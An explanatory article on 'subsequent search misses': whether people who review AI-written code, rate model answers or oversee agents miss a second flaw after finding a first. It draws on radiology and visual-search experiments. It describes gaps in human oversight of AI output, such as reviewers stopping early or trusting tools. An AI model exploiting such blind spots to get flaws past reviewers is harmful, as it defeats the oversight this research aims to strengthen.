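# Do human reviewers of AI output stop looking after the first flaw they find?

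## The question and the kinds of review it concerns

People who check X-rays, luggage or computer code for a living sometimes find one problem and miss another that they would have caught if it had been the only one. Psychologists call the missed problem a subsequent search miss, and radiologists, who described the error in the 1960s, call it satisfaction of search. Most of the research concerns medical images and simple laboratory displays. Whether the same thing happens to people who review AI output is a newer question. It has practical importance because companies rely on human reviewers to catch mistakes in the code, answers and actions that AI systems now produce in very large amounts.

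Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI coding agent to let customers download their old invoices. The agent writes sixty lines of code with two flaws. A function that fetches a single invoice is named `getAllInvoices`, which almost any reader will notice. Further down, the code checks that the person asking has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that person, so a customer who changes the invoice number in the web address can read a stranger's bill. A reviewer comments on the name and sends the change back. The agent renames the function, the reviewer approves the change, and the shop puts the code into service with the ownership check still missing.

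The item is the single thing under review, here the code change. A flaw is a problem in the item that the reviewer ought to report, and the hit rate is the share of flaws the reviewer reports. In this example the reviewer reported one of two, so the hit rate is 50%. If the reviewer had also objected to a correct date format, that would have been a false alarm. Both hits and false alarms need to be counted, because a reviewer who objects to every line has a perfect hit rate but is useless. A false alarm can also be the first "flaw" a reviewer finds. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, note that missing a second abnormality in radiology is especially serious when the first turns out not to be real and the missed one is malignant.

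A subsequent search miss is a flaw that a reviewer misses because they found another in the same item, and would have found if it were the only one. A single review can't show whether the missing ownership check is one, because the reviewer may know little about security and might have missed it even if every name were good. No one can observe how the same reviewer would have handled the other version, but researchers can compare groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 reviewers read the change as the agent wrote it. All of them report the bad name and 45 report the missing check. Another 100 read a copy in which the function has a sensible name, and 60 of them report the missing check. Of the 55 misses in the first group, about 40 would have happened anyway, and the other 15 are subsequent search misses. Radiologists and psychologists run much the same comparison with matched pairs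 of images.

### What reviewers have to deliver

How much further a reviewer has reason to look after finding a first flaw depends on what they were asked to deliver, which varies a lot among people who check AI output.

Code reviewers decide whether to approve a change. At Google, where almost every change needs a review before it enters the company's code, the author uploads the change, reviewers comment on the new lines, and the author revises and uploads again. This repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The primary goal is to get another engineer's consent, and the comments serve that goal. Reviewers are not asked for a complete list of flaws, and the company encourages them to approve a change that improves the code rather than hold out for a perfect one. Approval covers whether the code is correct and comprehensible, whether it suits that part of the codebase,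 and whether it follows the conventions of its programming language. In most reviews, one person judges all of this. If the online shop works the same way, the reviewer who notices a bad name, which is largely a matter of convention, is also the person its customers depend on to notice the missing check.

Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found that AI-assisted authoring makes code review more burdensome, partly because of the number and size of the changes and partly because authors take too little responsibility for what they submit. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined, consistently applied standards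 for reviewing AI-written code. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, most reviewers of such code must largely decide for themselves when a review is finished.

A red-teamer attacks an AI system on its developer's behalf, for instance by looking for a wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. One successful attack is often all the job requires, and some exercises score or pay red-teamers by their successful attacks. The item under review is the whole system, which has no clear boundaries, unlike an X-ray or a sixty-line code change, so it is hard to say what "the rest of the item" means for a red-teamer who stops after one success. Nobody knows how many flaws the system contains, so a true hit rate can't be calculated.

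Raters of model answers supply training data. In the most common arrangement, a developer shows a rater two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and trains the model toward the kind of answer that raters prefer. Raters sometimes add a score or a short explanation. Missing a second flaw can reverse the rater's preference. Suppose answer A gets a date wrong and cites a court case that does not exist, while answer B contains only one arithmetic slip. A rater who catches the date and the arithmetic but overlooks the invented case may well choose A.

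Overseers of agents check what a system does as well as what it writes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. These developers set limits before a task began, drew up plans with the agent, and reviewed the results afterwards, but rarely watched the agent at work. In such a review, the overseer may examine a set of changed files or the agent's own log of its actions, and decides whether to accept the work or send it back. The developers mostly handed over small tasks. An agent that works alone for a day leaves a much longer record, with more room for flaws beyond the first.

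### Why a rejection does not make the second flaw harmless

Sending the invoice change back stopped the faulty code from going through, but it was not enough, because a rejected item is usually repaired, and the author repairs what the reviewer reported. An AI agent told to rename a function gets no hint that an ownership check is missing. The reviewer then sees a second version without its most visible flaw, and may look only at the renamed lines. The written history of the change now includes a sensible comment and a prompt correction, as it would after a careful review.

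Rereading all the code after every fix is safe but tedious. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt obliged to do it because the agent might have changed code in several places, sometimes needlessly. A flaw that the agent introduces while renaming the function is not a subsequent search miss, because it was not there when the reviewer found the first flaw. A reviewer who rereads only the renamed lines will miss both kinds of flaw.

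Training data often get no second round of review, and what a model learns from them depends on the form of the rater's label. If the rater marks the answer with the invented court case as bad, training will push the model away from the whole answer, so missing the invented case does little harm. If the rater marks only the date as wrong, the training data contain nothing to discourage inventing court cases. Worse, a developer may correct the date and keep the answer as a good example, which teaches the model to imitate the flaw the rater missed. Under some labelling schemes, raters mark only the first wrong step in a solution, so later steps are unlabelled by design.

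Similarly, a developer who blocks only the wording that a red-teamer reported leaves other wordings that still work. The problem is obvious in medicine, where the research began, because treating a broken rib does nothing for the tumour next to it.

### Five reasons for missing it

The bare facts fit at least five explanations for why the reviewer of the invoice change missed the ownership check, and these call for different remedies.

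The reviewer may have commented on the bad name on line 8 and closed the file before reaching line 41. Stopping early can be reasonable. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, compares it to picking blueberries, where the best policy is to leave a bush once its yield falls below the average for the field, even though berries remain on it. A reviewer with a dozen changes waiting could reason the same way. But the policy suits berries because they are all worth about the same, and Wolfe warns that it could be a bad one for a radiologist, who might stop looking for metastases in one patient because other cases promised a better yield.

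The reviewer may instead have read all sixty lines and still missed the flaw on line 41. Part of their attention may still have been on the first flaw. Their attention may also have narrowed to similar flaws, so that after catching a bad name, for example, they looked for more bad names. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate theories, each with some evidence.

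The reviewer could also have missed the security flaw because they were tired or because such flaws are rare. At the end of a long afternoon, or after forty changes in a row without a security flaw, they might have overlooked the missing check even if the names in the change had been perfect.

A reviewer may also stop looking because they trust a machine's list of problems. If a checking tool has already gone over the change and warned only about the bad name, the reviewer may confirm that warning and assume the remaining lines are sound. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used automated tests in roughly this way. They used failing tests to decide which parts to inspect and relied on passing tests instead of reading the code.

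Finally, the reviewer may have stopped because they were following a rule. In *Navigating a CL in review* ("CL" stands for changelist, a single self-contained change), Google advises its reviewers to send comments immediately if they find major design problems in the main part of a change. Reviewing the rest "might be a waste of time", because much of that code is likely to disappear in the redesign. ChainSafe's *reviewer guide*, a company handbook, has nearly the same wording and adds an explicit instruction to stop. The reasoning is sound as long as the code does disappear. It does not apply to a badly named function, which can be fixed quickly and leaves the surrounding code in place. For changes without major design problems, Google advises reviewers to go through every file.

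Overlooking the missing check is a subsequent search miss in the full sense if the reviewer ended the search early or looked without seeing, because in both cases finding the first flaw caused the miss. Tiredness and rarity don't qualify, because in the comparison with two groups of 100 reviewers they would lower the hit rate for both versions of the code alike. Trust in a machine is harder to classify. The first flaw contributed if the tool's warning about the name drew the reviewer away from line 41, even though the reviewer did not find that flaw unaided, but it did not contribute if the reviewer would have trusted an empty list just as readily.

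A rule requiring reviewers to stop after finding a flaw can produce the same figures as early termination, with reviewers catching the second flaw when it is alone and missing it when a design problem comes first. Training them to look harder would not help in that case, because their attention has not failed. Getting the second flaw reported would require changing the rule.

### From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search miss"

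Radiologists studied their own mistakes for more than a decade before they named this one. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, traces the interest to a 1947 paper comparing X-ray methods for mass tuberculosis screening. No method stood out as the best, but the experts who read the films often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings, which alarmed the profession. Radiology was convenient for counting such errors because an X-ray film, unlike a bedside examination, stays the same however many people look at it.

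Tuddenham in 1961 and 1963, and Smith in 1967, described the error of missing a second abnormality, according to the dates in a research grant abstract on Grantome. Wolfe credits Tuddenham with the phrase "satisfaction of search", while Adamo and colleagues credit Smith. As Hollingworth and colleagues explain the idea behind it, a radiologist read an image to decide whether it was abnormal, so finding one abnormality satisfied the goal and the reading could end. A code reviewer deciding whether to approve a change or send it back could follow the same logic, since one flaw is enough to send it back.

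The phrase "satisfaction of search" assumes an explanation, early termination, that experiments have only partly supported. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, psychologists who study visual search, therefore suggested "subsequent search misses", which Wolfe calls a more "theory-neutral" term. *Great expectations*, a study of how instructions affect people searching for targets, gives a slightly different reason for the change, which is that several mental mechanisms are at work and the name should reflect this. The newer term describes only the order of events, a find and then a miss. The older term is still used, including in the title of a 2026 study by Hollingworth and colleagues that tested early termination again.

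## How a subsequent miss is measured, and how large the effect is

Radiologists had discussed satisfaction of search for almost thirty years before anyone tested it in a laboratory. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) introduced a method for testing it, which many later radiology studies follow.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

The researchers took chest X-rays that already showed an abnormality, the native lesion, and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot of the kind that can turn out to be lung cancer. The nodule never overlapped the native lesion, which was identical in both versions. Radiologists read the X-rays with and without the nodule, and the researchers scored only the responses about the native lesion. A simulated nodule may be easier to spot than a real one, but that does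 not spoil the comparison, because the researchers did not score responses about the nodule.

The radiologists detected the native lesions less accurately when the nodule was present. The evidence for this was reasonable but not overwhelming. When the researchers averaged results over the individual readers, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time on two measures of accuracy. When they pooled all the readers' responses instead, the figure for one of those measures was 8%, above the usual 5% threshold.

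The version without the nodule is the matched control, like the copy of the invoice change with a sensible function name. It shows how many of the misses would have happened even if there had been no first flaw to find.

Comparing first finds with second finds in the same X-rays would not show this, because people tend to find the easier flaw first. The second is usually harder, so it would have a lower hit rate even if it appeared alone. Reviewers of the invoice change, for example, would catch the bad function name more often than the missing ownership check even if they saw each flaw separately.

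### Ability and willingness to report

Hits can fall either because a reader becomes worse at telling a lesion from healthy tissue or because the reader becomes less willing to report anything doubtful. Researchers separate these two causes with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays with a lesion and 100 without, and rates from 0 to 100 how confident they are that each shows a lesion. Counting only ratings above 80 as reports of a lesion might give 30 hits and 5 false alarms, while counting all ratings above 40 might give 60 and 20. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, and the ROC curve runs through these points. Metz explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that the curve covers every combination of hits and false alarms the reader could achieve by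 being stricter or more lenient. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and a better reader's curve bows towards the top left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. The area under the curve, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, was one of the two accuracy measures in the 1990 experiment.

Adamo and colleagues' 2021 review describes two patterns found in radiology experiments. In the first, hits fall while false alarms stay the same. The radiologist in the example might go from 60 hits to 50, with false alarms still at 20, which puts them on a lower curve because they have become worse at detecting lesions. In the second, both fall, say to 50 hits and 14 false alarms. The radiologist may then be on the same curve as before but with a stricter cut-off, which is called a criterion shift.

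A code reviewer could shift in the same way. After sending the invoice change back over the function name, they might notice that line 41 doesn't check who owns the invoice, decide that another part of the program probably does, and say nothing. If they hadn't already found a flaw, they might have asked about the missing check. Hit rates alone can't distinguish this reviewer from one who never saw the problem.

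The distinction became important when the Iowa group that had run the 1990 experiment repeated it on digital images. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reports that 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed some other abnormality, such as pneumonia, a rib fracture or an aneurysm. This time the nodule did not affect accuracy. At a cut-off that allowed false alarms on 10% of the X-rays without such an abnormality, the radiologists detected about 33% of the abnormalities both with and without the nodule.

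They did become less willing to report when the nodule was present. At the middle of their range of cut-offs, the hit rate fell from 35% to 29%, and the rate of false alarms about anything other than a nodule fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. They spent about as long on the images with the nodule as on those without, so a shorter search does not explain the change.

Berbaum and colleagues also reanalysed the film experiments of 1990 and 2000 with similar modern methods. They found the loss of accuracy and also a criterion shift that nobody had recognised at the time. By 2015 only the shift remained. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible. The shift has since appeared again in Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz's *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, where added nodules lowered the false-alarm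 rate from 10% to 5% and the hit rate from 39% to 33%.

A reviewer who changes in this way hasn't necessarily become worse at the job. If 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious flaw, a shift of the size that Krupinski and colleagues measured would prevent about 48 needless objections to sound changes but let three more serious flaws through. That would be a bad trade if the flaws expose customers' bills to strangers, though it might be a good one if they are clumsy function names.

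### How the order of finds can create an effect

The 1990 design counts every X-ray with a nodule, whether or not the radiologist found the nodule and whichever lesion they found first. Psychologists who took up the subject around 2010 came to want a narrower measure, because their theories concern what happens after a first find. Many of them selected the displays in which people had found the easy target first, calculated how often those people then found the hard one, and compared this with the hit rate for the hard target when it appeared alone. This comparison can show an effect where none exists.

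Suppose reviewers check 100 code changes, each with one easy flaw and one hard flaw. They always find the easy flaw. They find the hard one half of the time, whether or not the easy one is there, so finding the easy flaw doesn't make them any worse at finding the hard one. They report both flaws in 50 changes, and in 10 of those they happen to find the hard flaw first. That leaves 40 changes in which they find the easy flaw and then the hard one, and 50 in which they find only the easy one. Their hit rate for the hard flaw after finding the easy one is therefore 40 out of 90, or 44%, compared with 50% when the hard flaw is alone. A researcher would report a loss of almost six percentage points.

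The error comes from the 10 changes that dropped out. Reviewers found the hard flaw in every one of them, so leaving them out removes only successes. The single-flaw changes still include the cases where the reviewer happened to notice the hard flaw right away. The error grows the more often reviewers find the hard flaw first. If they found it first in half of the double finds, the detection rate would be 25 out of 75, or 33%, still with no real effect.

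In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) proposed keeping the biased figure but comparing it with a better baseline than the hit rate for the hard flaw alone. Their baseline is a calculation of what the figure would be, bias included, if finding one flaw had no influence on finding the other.

Call the hit rate for the hard flaw alone *h*, the hit rate for the easy flaw alone *e*, and the share of double finds in which the easy flaw comes first *r*. If the two finds are independent, reviewers find both flaws in a share *e × h* of the items, and find both with the easy one first in a share *e × h × r*. They find only the easy one in a share *e × (1 − h)*. Those last two groups together make up all the items in which the easy flaw came first, so the expected hit rate for the hard flaw among them is:

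*(e × h × r) / (e × h × r + e × (1 − h))*

In the example, *e* is 1, *h* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. The reviewers also scored 44%, so the measured effect is zero, as it should be. A real effect would produce a rate below 44%. *e* appears in every term and cancels out, so the prediction depends only on how hard the second flaw is to find and how consistently it comes second.

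Items with a single flaw are used to estimate *h* and *e*. The simplest way to estimate *r* is from items with two flaws, but then the prediction is partly based on the same data it is tested against. Becker and colleagues therefore also estimated *r* from single targets alone. They compared each of a person's search times for one kind of target with each of that person's search times for the other, and counted how often each kind was found faster. The two estimates gave similar results.

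They tested the correction on two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. The usual calculation showed a statistically significant effect in both experiments. When they instead compared the same figures with the formula's prediction, the effect disappeared, and the data favoured "no effect" over an effect by factors of 4.5 to about 7.

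Becker and colleagues suspect that some radiological studies have a similar problem. They point to a 1994 experiment on missed fractures, where the effect was significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the distracting fracture. This suspicion may go too far, because if finds are independent, readers spot the other fracture just as often in the excluded cases as in the rest, and excluding them should not change the hit rate. The selection error in the worked example comes instead from sorting by order. Excluding those cases would distort the result if finding the other fracture had made readers miss the distracting one, but that would itself be a subsequent search miss.

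Anyone using a company's code-review records to measure how often reviewers report a second flaw after a first has to account for the order of the finds, which can exaggerate the effect, and for differences in reviewers' skill, which can hide it. Reviewers who catch the first flaw tend to be better than average, so they are also more likely to catch the second. Becker and colleagues account for this by doing the calculation separately for each participant. A company could do the same only if each of its reviewers had seen many changes with known flaws.

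### Four effect sizes from one set of data

The choice of calculation greatly changes the measured size of the effect, even where the effect is real. For example, in an experiment by Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019), reported in *How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors*, 30 students looked for T shapes among L shapes, with up to 15 seconds for each display of 25 items. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were pale. Each display had three versions: one with a dark T and a pale T, one with an L in place of the dark T, and one with an L in place of the pale T. The students found the pale T 64% of the time when it was the only target, but 45% of the time after they had found the dark one, a gap of 19 points.

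Adamo and colleagues used the matched versions to correct for the order of finds, which could inflate this gap. Whenever a student found the pale T first in a display with two targets, the researchers left out that display and its single-target version. The pale Ts in the remaining single-target displays were slightly harder to find, with a hit rate of 62%, so the gap shrank to 17 points.

Becker and colleagues objected that this removes only a small part of the bias, because it assumes that the arrangement of the letters determines how hard a target is to find. If it did, the displays in which students found the pale T first should also have been the ones in which they found the pale T alone faster than the dark T alone. This was true of fewer than half of those displays. A student may happen to look near a target on one occasion and not on the next. *In simple but challenging search tasks,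 most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) supports this view. The researchers showed people the same displays twice to see whether they missed the same targets both times, and concluded that most misses were due to chance.

To compare methods, psychologists use a measure of effect size called Cohen's d. Here it is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the loss, which measures how much the loss varied from student to student. For the 19-point gap the standard deviation was 11.6 points, so d is 1.63. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. The review by Adamo and colleagues lists the results of four methods on these data:

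| Baseline for the pale T | Compared with its hit rate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All displays where it was alone | when students also found the dark T, in either order | 0.93 |
| All displays where it was alone | after students found the dark T first | 1.63 |
| Matched displays where it was alone | after students found the dark T first | 1.50 |
| Rate expected if finds are independent | after students found the dark T first | 0.95 |

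The oldest method, in the first row, gives almost the same answer as the newest because it keeps the double finds in both orders. In the example of the 100 code changes, it would give the correct figure, 50 out of 100. Researchers introduced the selection error later, when they narrowed the analysis to finds that really were subsequent. Becker and colleagues also tried the simplest test, which counts every pale T that students found in the two-target displays, whether or not they found the other target. It gave 0.79, still a substantial effect.

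These students missed more pale Ts when a dark one was present, but the calculation that many psychologists used in the 2010s makes the effect look about 70% larger than the corrected calculation does. Many published papers do not report the order in which participants found the targets, so outside readers cannot correct their figures.

The simple test can't show that finding the dark T caused the misses. The presence of a second target might cause them on its own, for instance by drawing the student's eye even if the student never reports it. A company that wants to know how many flaws reviewers miss can ignore this difference. It matters more to someone choosing a remedy, since a remedy such as pausing after each find wouldn't prevent a distraction that occurs before the first one.

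### Students and radiologists on simulated mammograms

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects against these misses. It compared 34 people who had experience of breast imaging, mostly radiologists and trainee radiologists, with 42 students who had none. All participants searched computer-generated breast images for up to two lesions, which could be masses or calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Fifteen images had two lesions, 30 were matching images with one of the two removed, and 7 had none.

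The participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of second lesions after finding a first. This gap of 22.6 points was almost the same for students and experienced searchers. Experienced searchers took an average of 16 seconds to read a single-lesion image correctly, compared with 26 for students. Students found 37% of second lesions of the same kind as the first and only 19% of those of the other kind, while experienced searchers found about 30% of each.

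The 22.6-point difference probably overstates the effect, because the researchers used matched images to control for difficulty, the method that Becker and colleagues had criticised. As a rough calculation, if people had a 52.2% chance of finding each lesion, whatever else was in the image, they would find both lesions in 27% of the two-lesion images and at least one in 77%. The hit rate for second lesions would then be 35% (27% divided by 77%), even if finding one lesion had no effect on finding the other. The observed rate of 29.6% is less than six points below that. The calculation treats all lesions as equally visible and all participants as equally good, and both simplifications make the expected rate too low, so the true effect is likely to be between six and 22.6 points.

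Some of the loss may also reflect a criterion shift. Experienced searchers clicked on healthy tissue in 51% of the images with one lesion and 34% of those with two, and the students' false alarms fell similarly. However, the participants knew that no image contained more than two lesions, so anyone who had found one had less reason to click on a doubtful spot. The researchers did not collect the confidence ratings needed to draw ROC curves.

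Oddly, professionals also did no better than students at finding even a single lesion, probably because the task made little use of their expertise. All the masses were identical, as were all the calcifications, so students could learn the two shapes in six practice trials. Nobody could zoom in or adjust the contrast, as radiologists normally do. The result is a reason not to assume that senior code reviewers are immune to subsequent misses, but it cannot show that experience is useless in real mammography, let alone in software.

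### Severe injuries do not hide more than minor ones

Experiments have repeatedly failed to confirm many radiologists' belief that the most dramatic injuries cause the most misses because they take up all of the reader's attention. In Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues' *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (2007), readers detected fewer subtle fractures when the researchers added minor fractures to the case, but not when they added severe ones.

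In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012) assembled 70 simulated patients from X-rays of three parts of the body. The first part showed an injury that needed immediate treatment in one condition and no injury in the other. The 24 readers were no less accurate at detecting subtle fractures in the second and third parts after seeing the major injury.

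*Trauma in CT* (Schartz, Madsen and colleagues, 2016) then put both injuries in the same image. The researchers took 35 CT scans of severely injured necks, paired each with a similar scan of an uninjured neck, and added the same minor fracture to both scans in 16 of the pairs. Twenty radiologists detected the added fractures slightly less well in the severely injured necks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and was no larger than earlier studies had found with lesser injuries. Because each pair came from two different patients, the comparison was less tightly controlled than in the 1990 experiment, where the two X-rays differed only in the nodule. The study could have missed a modest effect, but probably not an especially large one of the kind radiologists expected.

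The readers did not rush through the rest of the scan either. They spent 42 seconds longer on cases with a major injury than on those without one, according to Walter's news report on the experiment, *Do severe injuries distract radiologists from finding minor issues*.

If the same holds for code, a reviewer who has found a security hole that exposes every customer's password is no more likely to miss the next flaw than one who has found a badly named function. A company that required a second review only after serious flaws were found would then skip many of the reviews that need one. But the radiologists in these experiments had to read every case to the end. Many code reviewers don't, and Google tells reviewers who find a serious design problem to send their comments straight away.

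## Stopping early or looking on without seeing

Hit rates can't show whether a reviewer who missed the ownership check stopped before line 41 or read it and noticed nothing wrong. To distinguish the two, researchers have timed people's searches and tracked their eyes. Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that people keep looking but fail to see. An experiment published in August 2026 provides stronger evidence that people stop early.

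### Four explanations

Early termination, the explanation behind the old name "satisfaction of search", is simply that readers stop looking once they have found a flaw.

According to the perceptual set theory, finding one abnormality primes the reader to look for more of the same kind. For example, a radiologist who has spotted a fracture starts looking for other fractures and misses a tumour.

Under the resource depletion theory, the first flaw continues to occupy part of the reader's attention and working memory (the small store that keeps a few things in mind at once), leaving less capacity to recognise another flaw.

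In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues proposed an attentional template theory that combines the other three. A template is a mental picture of what a person is looking for. Before a search, it can be stored in long-term memory, where it takes up little capacity. When the person finds a flaw, the template returns to working memory as a picture of that particular flaw. There it uses up capacity and steers attention towards similar flaws. Both problems ease as the template fades during the rest of the search. This would explain why people who stop soon after finding a flaw miss more, but Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

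The explanations differ in what they predict about time, gaze and the resemblance between the two flaws:

| Explanation | Time spent looking | Gaze | Second flaws most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | Shorter after a find | Never reaches many of the missed flaws | Any kind |
| Perceptual set | Unchanged | May skip the missed flaw or rest on it | Those unlike the first |
| Resource depletion | Unchanged | Rests on many of the missed flaws | Any kind, especially if hard to recognise |
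| Attentional template | Unchanged, but longer searches produce fewer misses | Rests on many of the missed flaws | Those unlike the first, mainly soon after the find |

### Radiologists who looked and still missed

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, ran the first test of early termination by timing ten readers of chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the abnormality already in the X-ray after 25. The nodule made readers less accurate, but they took the same total time whether an image contained two lesions, one or none. If they had stopped at the nodule, they would have finished those X-rays much sooner than the others.

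The researchers attributed the effect to both "perceptual capture" and "strategic halting of search". They also found that interrupting the readers to time their finds lowered accuracy, so the measurement may have disturbed the reading.

Eye tracking produced stronger evidence against early termination. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists read ten chest X-rays, nine of which showed an abnormality, with and without an added nodule. They again detected fewer of the original abnormalities when the nodule was present, but not because they looked elsewhere. They looked at the abnormalities they missed beside a nodule for 9.4 seconds, about as long as the 9.5 seconds they spent looking at those they detected without a nodule before reporting them.

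Gaze can't show what went wrong during those nine seconds. Wolfe and colleagues describe a standard division of misses into three types. In a search error, the eyes never land on or near the target. In a recognition error, the person looks at the target too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, they look for long enough but reject it. A radiologist who became stricter about what to report, as in the criterion shifts that the Iowa group later found, would also look at an abnormality for nine seconds and not report it.

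Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, also tracked radiologists' eyes, but in their study the nodules were subtle and the other abnormalities obvious. The eight radiologists missed more nodules when an obvious abnormality was present, but the nodules did not make them miss the obvious abnormalities. They had looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed, but had looked for long only at those on otherwise normal images. An obvious abnormality therefore seems to have made them dismiss nodules faster.

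This experiment is sometimes cited as evidence of early termination, because the radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities. But they had at most 30 seconds per image, and Adamo and colleagues point out that the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so nobody knows when they would have chosen to stop. Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999) concluded from a later eye-tracking study, *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds*, that prominent abnormalities don't change the search strategy but interfere with recognising nodules.

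Adamo's doctoral dissertation, *Grabbing Your Attention* (2016), reports that students searching for letters on a screen in a laboratory experiment never looked at 55% of the second targets they missed, compared with 8% for the radiologists in the 1995 study. One possible reason is that radiologists know where disease tends to appear, whereas the letters could be anywhere. The students rarely quit immediately after their first find, but they didn't look at every letter when they continued. An unvisited target also doesn't prove that someone stopped early, because people whose working memory is occupied take in less from the edges of their vision and may not notice that a spot is worth looking at.

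### Less time for everything else

These results count against the simplest version of early termination, in which people quit as soon as they find something. They don't exclude a milder version, in which people keep looking but spend less time on the rest of the item than they otherwise would. Total reading time is a poor test of the milder version, as Hollingworth and colleagues argue, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the first lesion. If a radiologist reads two X-rays for 46 seconds each but spends ten of those seconds on a nodule in one, only 36 seconds remain for the rest of that X-ray.

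CT scans make it possible to distinguish stopping early from looking on without seeing, because each nodule appears on only a few of a scan's many slices. In *Satisfaction of search from detection of pulmonary nodules in computed tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013), 32 radiology residents and fellows (doctors still in specialist training) read chest scans with and without added nodules. They spent nine seconds more on average on slices with an added nodule than on the same slices without it, and twelve seconds less on the remaining slices. Total time did not differ significantly, so timing only the whole scan would not have revealed the change.

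When nodules were present, these readers missed more of the other abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under their ROC curve stayed the same. This is the pattern of a criterion shift, in which readers become more reluctant to report abnormalities. But shorter viewing may have contributed to this pattern, because a reader who spends less time on a slice has fewer chances to notice a real lesion or to mistake a blood vessel for one.

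The 2015 chest X-ray experiment is open to a similar doubt. Berbaum and colleagues inferred from its equal inspection times that readers had become reluctant to report but had not searched less. But readers could have spent longer on the nodule and less time searching the rest of the image, and a single X-ray has no slices to time separately to check this.

People also differ in how long they keep searching after finding one target. In an experiment described in Adamo's dissertation, those who stopped sooner missed more second targets. This held even after the researchers controlled for each person's score on a separate test of sustained attention, so differences in sustained attention alone don't explain it.

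### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to measure searching time separately from reporting time. They asked 60 people without medical training to find "ghosts", semi-transparent faces blended into photographs of forests and jungles. Some faces stood out fairly well, while others closely matched the leaves and branches around them. Each photograph contained one face, two or none. When participants saw a face, they clicked it, rated their confidence, and reported whether it looked happy or angry. They then resumed the search, and clicked a cross when they thought they had found everything. They had 30 minutes for 60 photographs.

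Thirty-six of the photographs came in three matched versions. One had both an obvious face and a faint one, one had only the obvious face, and one had only the faint face. Each participant saw one version of each photograph.

Participants found 95% of the obvious faces. They found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when an obvious one was also present. The researchers then applied the correction that Becker and colleagues had devised for the order of finds. If finding the obvious face had made no difference, participants should have gone on to find the faint one 55.4% of the time. They did so 46.2% of the time, which left a loss of about nine points after the correction.

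Participants reported about the same confidence in the faint faces they found in both conditions, which gives no sign of a criterion shift. However, they clicked on empty forest in fewer than 5% of these photographs, and with so few false alarms, a shift would have been hard to detect.

To test for early termination, the researchers compared two kinds of failed search, leaving out the time spent clicking and answering questions. When participants missed a faint face, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up if it was the only face, and for 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one. They usually found the obvious face within about three and a half seconds, so they kept looking for roughly nine seconds more. This shorter search is a mild form of early termination, and an eye-tracking study that measured only whether people kept looking would not have detected it.

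The most informative result is that people who kept searching longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint faces in the two-face photographs (r = 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). An obvious face also interfered less with their detection of faint ones (r = −0.32). The researchers measured this extra search time in photographs that contained only an obvious face, where individual averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds.

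The correlation of −0.32 matters more for the theory than the 0.54. Careful people might search longer and also find more faces of every sort, which could produce the 0.54 even if the first find had no effect. The size of the loss is harder to explain that way, because the loss compares each person's hit rate with their own hit rate for faint faces alone. Still, a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. The true link may be stronger, since each person's loss is measured from just 12 photographs of each type and is therefore noisy. Showing that stopping early causes the misses would require an experiment that compares people made to look for longer with people who stop when they like.

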